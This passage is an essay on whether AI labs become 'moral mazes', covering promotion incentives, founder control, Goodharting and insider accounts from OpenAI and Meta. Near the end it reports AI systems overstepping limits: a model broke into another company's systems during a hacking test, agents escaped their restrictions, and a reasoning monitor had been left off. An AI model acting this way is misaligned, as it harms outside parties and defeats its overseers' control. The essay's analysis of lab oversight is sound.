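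These firms selected strongly for sales rather than loyalty or ruthlessness, so the study does not support Mowshowitz's selection explanation. It fits the incentive explanation better. Firms seem to accept worse managers because the hope of promotion makes everyone else work harder, and firms that already rewarded sales with strong performance pay gave sales less weight in promotions.

It also shows that a company can end up with bad managers by promoting on merit. But it does not refute Jackall, because most of these workers were taking their first step into management from a job with a clear measure of success, and Jackall thought that results stop setting people apart only above a certain rank. We would learn more about mazes from a similar study of promotions from middle to upper management, if anyone could find an equally good measure of performance at that level.

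### What middle managers are for

Some of what looks like a maze from below may be useful work. The veteran middle manager who commented on Arnold's post also defended the job. Suppose one team finds a more efficient way to make its widget, but the change stops it from fitting another widget that the team knows nothing about. Or the factory wants a widget to be blue because that is easier, the marketing team wants it red because red sells, and the logistics team mostly wants it smaller so that it stacks better. None of these teams can settle the matter, and the chief executive shouldn't spend time on it. A few middle managers have to compare the options, and two of the three teams will probably think the managers don't know what they're doing.

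The commenter also warned about chief executives who try to do without middle managers. Many of these executives once made widgets themselves and have strong but outdated opinions about widgets. Arnold replied that he had never meant that a large company could do without middle managers, only that people with a subtle goal should think hard before growing enough to need many.

This defence weakens Arnold's claim that middle managers are cut off from reality. A conflict between two teams' plans is also real, and a middle manager may be the only person who can see it. But he can still settle it in favour of the team whose boss is more useful to him. To find out whether he does, we would have to look at how such disputes end, and the losing team's opinion is not a reliable guide.

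Jobs that seem pointless can still be profitable. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, faul_sname imagined a company with a billion users, each worth 25 cents a year. A new employee who costs $250,000 pays for himself if he increases the number of users by 0.1%, or one million. Such a small improvement may seem trivial, even to him. Having many employees who can't explain why their work matters is therefore weak evidence of careerism or badly designed rewards.

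### What difference it makes to the remedy

If incentives are the main cause, replacing managers is mostly a waste of effort, because their successors will soon behave the same way. The company should change what it rewards and record who made which decision, which Jackall's firms did not do. It should also stop relying on promotion as the main reward. Many technology companies have a separate career path for specialists, which lets an excellent engineer earn more without managing anyone.

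If selection is the main cause, the company has to change who wins promotion, perhaps by taking the decision away from a candidate's immediate boss. Fewer layers would also help, since each promotion repeats the selection. But people can fake whatever quality the company starts looking for. Benson and colleagues found that salespeople who shared credit with more colleagues made better managers, yet firms did not consistently promote them, possibly because workers could then start adding colleagues' names to their sales. A reputation for integrity is probably harder to fake, though a careerist has years to build one.

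A company that doesn't know which problem it has could reasonably start by changing its rewards, because that is easier to reverse than a round of dismissals. If its managers then improve only in what it measures, it probably also has to look at whom it promotes.

Neither remedy would have been enough at NASA, where people were following the rules and thought the risk acceptable. Vaughan suggests requiring less proof to stop than to go ahead. NASA was right to demand rigorous numbers from engineers who wanted to launch, but in conditions nobody had faced before, it should have accepted a less exact judgment from the experts who wanted to wait. An AI lab could adopt the same rule for releasing a model. The rule would sometimes delay a release unnecessarily, but it would help whether the managers were careerists or had just grown used to worrying test results.

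## Are AI labs different in ways that matter?

Jackall's companies and NASA were large, established organizations when researchers studied them. The leading AI labs are mostly younger, their founders still have great power, and rivals would gladly hire many of their researchers. The labs also compete hard for customers, and outsiders can check the results of some of their work. Any of these differences might keep a lab from becoming a moral maze, or at least limit the damage if it does.

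### Founders who are still in charge

When Alex Ray wrote that basically every company becomes a moral maze, a commenter agreed but made an exception for companies still controlled by their founders. In the commenter's view, such founders often have so much legitimacy that maze dynamics only weakly affect what the company does in the world, so the founders' personality and beliefs should predict the company's behavior better. The commenter's example was Facebook's pivot to the "metaverse", a shared virtual world, which a maze probably could not have carried out.

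Ray partly agreed, since the people at the top of large technology companies are either founders or people who climbed through a maze. Ray concluded that it is probably slightly better for AI safety if founders stay in charge longer. But Ray wasn't sure about the Facebook example, and added that a company can keep its founder and still be a maze.

The commenter accepted this, and thought that all large founder-led companies are mazes to a typical employee. The founder's influence matters most for big, visible decisions. If AGI arrives through many small changes to many systems, maze dynamics will still matter most. The last reply was that the maze also filters the information founders receive, so even a founder who sincerely fears a dangerous model needs someone to tell him that he has one.

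This exception applies to much of the industry. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and two of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, are its chief executive and president. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. But a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board.

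Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust takes over once enough of them leave. His theory of mazes says that a careful founder can only slow a company from becoming a maze, so this arrangement could delay that for a long time but not prevent it.

However, founders' beliefs do not always predict how a company behaves. Anthropic's founders have warned about AI risk for years, yet Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Companies write these documents to satisfy investors and regulators, so this is weak evidence about how Anthropic would handle a dangerous model.

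Meta provides better evidence that a founder can override the managers below him. In spring 2026, it cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees (The Straits Times, *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy*, 2026). Orosz argues in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (2026) that the leadership ruined in weeks an engineering culture that had worked well for two decades. If he is right, a founder's power to overrule an unhealthy culture can just as easily destroy a healthy one.

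A powerful founder may also become the person everyone has to please. 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026) retells a Financial Times report in which someone familiar with OpenAI described executives competing for Altman's attention. 龙, writing about the same events in *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, noticed that several executives moved into new or vaguely defined jobs, such as "special projects", before they left. OpenAI said the departures were part of streamlining the company before it goes public. That may be true, but the competition for Altman's favor sounds very much like what Jackall described.

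### Researchers who can leave

If people can easily change jobs, they don't have to put up with a maze. One writer on LessWrong thought this severely weakened Mowshowitz's account of super-perfect competition, which depends on managers having nowhere better to go. But the writer added that changing jobs also helps people hide what they did wrong, as it did for Jackall's managers, and gives them less reason to care what happens to the company later. The writer compared this to parasites, which can do more harm to their hosts when they spread easily to new ones.

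Another commenter added that large companies used to promote managers from the ranks, so even middle managers remembered doing the actual work. Many companies, the commenter said, now hire professional managers who move between industries and bring their habits along. The original writer could not tell which effect of mobility was larger.

Some evidence suggests that habits travel between AI labs. Hasnain, in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes a former OpenAI engineer, Calvin French-Owen, on the "very significant" flow of engineers from Meta to OpenAI. French-Owen saw Meta's influence in OpenAI's basic software, including an in-house version of TAO, a system that Facebook built to store its social network. Copying a database is harmless, but we don't know whether the newcomers also brought Meta's ways of winning promotion.

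Leaving can also be expensive. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that as of July 2025 OpenAI could still bar former employees from ever selling shares they had already earned. A researcher with most of his wealth in such shares may find it hard to leave in protest, even if other labs would hire him.

The threat to leave gives staff power. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, almost all the company's employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and he did. They used their mobility to protect him from the board that was supposed to oversee him, so we can't assume that mobility makes leaders more accountable.

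More recently, OpenAI employees used their influence against a founder. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute, which was recorded in internal Slack messages. It began in June 2026, when the chief strategy officer gave employees a preview of a blog post. Jackall's managers would have thought it foolish to oppose a superior in this way. But it is easier to object to something that many colleagues have seen than to a test result that only a few people know about.

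### Competition between labs

A reader of Mowshowitz's sequence thought it had the effect of competition backwards, because a company with little competition can survive internal politics. The reader argued that Google and Microsoft can be mazes because patents and copyright protect them. Restaurants compete about as fiercely as any business, and they generally aren't mazes. The reader, who had worked in a restaurant, said that people there know what they should be doing and keep their jobs mostly by doing it well.

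Mowshowitz replied that he meant competition between people trying to get ahead inside an organization, and had never proposed reducing competition between companies. This clears up the misunderstanding, but a weaker form of the objection remains, since rivals could still beat a company whose managers compete wastefully.

Someone else suggested that restaurants avoid becoming mazes simply because most are small and have few management layers. The first reader thought they were small because intense competition forces companies to stay small. AI labs don't fit this explanation, since they have grown very fast while competing with one another.

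The commenter who pointed to the small size of restaurants also compared mazes to parasites, and noted that a company mostly competes with similar companies. If they all have the same problem, it doesn't put any of them at much of a disadvantage. This seems especially plausible for AI labs, which hire from one another.

Competition corrects some mistakes. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), which retells a TIME report, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. Because it had fallen behind, OpenAI scaled back its video generator Sora, a Disney partnership and a separate browser to concentrate on its coding tool, Codex.

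But labs also have a great deal of money to waste. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, enough to pay many unproductive managers for years. Customers notice a bad coding tool much sooner than a badly run safety test, so competition is more likely to keep a lab honest about how well its products work than about how dangerous they are.

### Work with a clear test

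Engineers who make a model more capable can check their progress with benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and the company can see whether customers pay for it. This gives the engineers a big advantage over the managers Jackall studied, whose performance was mostly a matter of interpretation.

Benchmarks can miss weaknesses that show up in revenue, as they did at OpenAI. According to 爱范儿, the company's models led the rankings while its products fell short. OpenAI cared whether a model could solve problems in the laboratory and neglected whether it could pick up an interrupted task or combine many files.

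Meta made a cruder mistake. Engineers there learned that performance reviews would consider how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) they used. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* describes how they began using tokens needlessly, and Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion in 30 days. The engineers were Goodharting, or optimizing the measure instead of the work, even though their output was fairly easy to inspect. This favors the incentive explanation, because one change to the reviews was enough to produce the behavior.

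Alignment researchers have fewer results to check. Arnold, who considers their feedback "incredibly poor", describes a researcher he calls David, who was used to asking colleagues to be more specific and to explain why they believed things. At a new organization, such questions came across as aggressive. David had trouble working out what people meant or whether their ideas made sense, and conversations felt partly like a status game. Arnold did not particularly blame middle managers for this, since many groups behave this way by default. But when no experiment can settle a question soon, asking questions like David's is one of the few remaining ways to check an idea.

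A lab could be fairly healthy where it builds models and much more maze-like where it judges whether they are safe. We would then learn little about how well it judges safety from its success at building models.

In July 2026, OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which had assessed whether models could cause severe or catastrophic harm. This makes the distinction harder to draw. As 龙 explains, senior staff in existing teams took over the work on biology, cybersecurity and other areas, and Brockman said the company was integrating safety more deeply into model development. The change could bring safety staff closer to the facts, but it could also leave them answering to managers judged mainly on releasing models, which would be worse than having their own boss.

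### Youth and rapid growth

Being young doesn't protect a company for long. One LessWrong commenter called startups corporate childhood, since everyone expects a successful one to become a hierarchy. But founders' early choices can affect how it develops.

The best evidence for this comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. From the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and their colleagues studied nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They asked whether the founders had originally expected people to stay for the money, the work or the company itself. They also asked whether the founders had planned to hire for skills, potential or cultural fit, and whether they had planned to rely on rules, direct supervision, professional standards or colleagues to keep people in line.

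Companies whose founders started with a bureaucratic model later had more managers and administrators than those whose founders relied on commitment to the company, even allowing for size. Companies that changed their model lost more staff. This supports the idea that founders can create lasting differences between labs. But the researchers counted managers, and a company with few managers can still punish people for bringing bad news.

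AI labs have also grown unusually fast. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Most of its staff arrived within the last two years, so the founders can't have trained many of them personally.

The leading labs don't publish their reporting chains, but we can estimate their length from the number of employees. If every manager has *s* direct reports, a company with *n* steps between the chief executive and the most junior staff can have at most 1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*ⁿ people. The table gives the smallest *n* that accommodates every employee, with Meta's size estimated from the scale of its spring layoffs.

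| Company | Employees | Steps with 5 direct reports each | Steps with 8 direct reports each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 940 | 5 | 4 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5,300 | 6 | 5 |
| Meta, after the 2026 layoffs | 72,000 | 7 | 6 |

Anthropic has close to six layers, the number at which Mowshowitz expects careerists to take over. Whether it reaches six depends on a guess about how many people each manager supervises. Meta has almost 14 times as many employees but only about one more layer. If the number of layers is what matters, the two companies should be more alike than their sizes suggest.

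A company without much of a hierarchy can still put heavy pressure on people. For *Engineering Culture* (1992), the sociologist Gideon Kunda did about a year of fieldwork at a large technology company he called Tech, where the founder was still in charge. Its managers gave engineers a lot of freedom and tried to make them identify with the company through speeches, workshops and slogans such as "do what's right." Many engineers worked extremely hard, and some burned out. They often joked about the official culture, but this rarely freed them from its influence.

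Employees at AI labs could be especially prone to keeping doubts to themselves because many believe that their work matters for the whole world. An engineer who shares the mission may stay quiet out of loyalty rather than ambition. He would be hard to distinguish from a careerist, but changing the bonus scheme wouldn't help him speak up.

### What people who worked there say

In July 2025, a few weeks after leaving OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen published the best-known account of working there. He had co-founded the software company Segment and had spent about a year at OpenAI, while its staff grew from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000. He found the company very meritocratic. In his account, leaders rose mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out, and many of the most competent leaders were not very good at political maneuvering or presenting to the whole company.

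This is almost the opposite of what Jackall found. Mowshowitz argues that employees can't see the maze around them. That applies less to French-Owen, who had already left, though Mowshowitz says his own view of past jobs changed over months rather than weeks. French-Owen had criticisms too. Futurism's *Moved Fast and Broke Things* quotes him as saying that "everything breaks when you scale that quickly," including the reporting structures.

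He also said the sprint to release Codex was probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade. Most nights he worked until 11 or midnight, then got up at 5:30 with a newborn. Kunda would have recognized this, although French-Owen seems to have been proud of it. He saw more safety work on practical risks, such as hate speech and help with biological weapons, than on theoretical ones, such as AI systems seeking power. We would expect roughly this if people prefer problems they can test.

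The Financial Times report of executives competing for Altman's attention came 13 months later. Growth may have made OpenAI more political by then, as Mowshowitz would predict. But both accounts could have been true all along, because French-Owen was an engineer describing mostly the people he worked with, while the newspaper's sources described executives.

Meta's AI group sounds much worse. In July 2025 Tijmen Blankevoort, a departing researcher who had worked on Llama, circulated a 2,000-word essay inside the company. "We are in a culture of fear," he wrote (NDTV, *Metastatic Cancer*, 2025). *Meta researcher criticizes company's AI culture in scathing essay* (2025) reports that he had yet to meet anyone in the group who truly enjoyed being there. Frightened employees are less likely to report problems, but fear can come from layoffs and confusion as well as from careerist managers.

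Saxe's *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)* describes in more detail how employees managed appearances. They used an internal version of Facebook to show how productive they were, and worried about whether their director had reacted with a heart. These reactions gave them a visible sign of their boss's opinion, which Jackall's managers had to guess. A team would draft a post together and publish it the next morning, when more people would see it. Yet Saxe also remembers genuine bonding over the craft.

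This evidence is thin. Three people who chose to write about their jobs can't represent the thousands who didn't, and the newspaper reports rely heavily on anonymous sources with their own reasons to talk. Nobody seems to have interviewed middle managers at an AI lab the way Jackall did. The accounts are enough to reject the idea that labs are all alike, but not to say how maze-like any one of them is.

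### Whether bad news reaches the top

In 2026 OpenAI had to explain serious incidents involving its models. In one, 龙 reports, a model broke into another company's systems during an internal test of its hacking ability. According to 爱范儿, the company paused training of more powerful models because agents had escaped their restrictions. OpenAI admitted that it had a tool to monitor the models' written reasoning for warning signs but hadn't turned it on, because it had underestimated what the models could do.

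This is some evidence against the bleakest predictions about labs. The bad news reached people who could stop the training, they stopped it even though that meant a real sacrifice, and OpenAI admitted an embarrassing mistake. Managers at a company like Alchemy would more likely have looked for someone to blame. But when a model breaks into somebody else's systems, the victim may go public anyway, so OpenAI had good reason to be candid.

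We can't tell from the admission whether anyone had asked to turn the tool on earlier. If nobody had, the mistake resembles NASA's, where people sincerely thought the risk was acceptable. If an engineer had asked and a manager had ignored the request because it would delay a test, the mistake would be much closer to what Ray fears. A lab could publicly describe either case as underestimating the model.

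Counting published incidents doesn't help much either. A lab that reports many incidents may be careless or unusually honest, and one that reports none may have managers who bury them. To know which explanation is right, we would need to know when someone first noticed each problem, when each superior heard about it, and what happened to the person who raised it.
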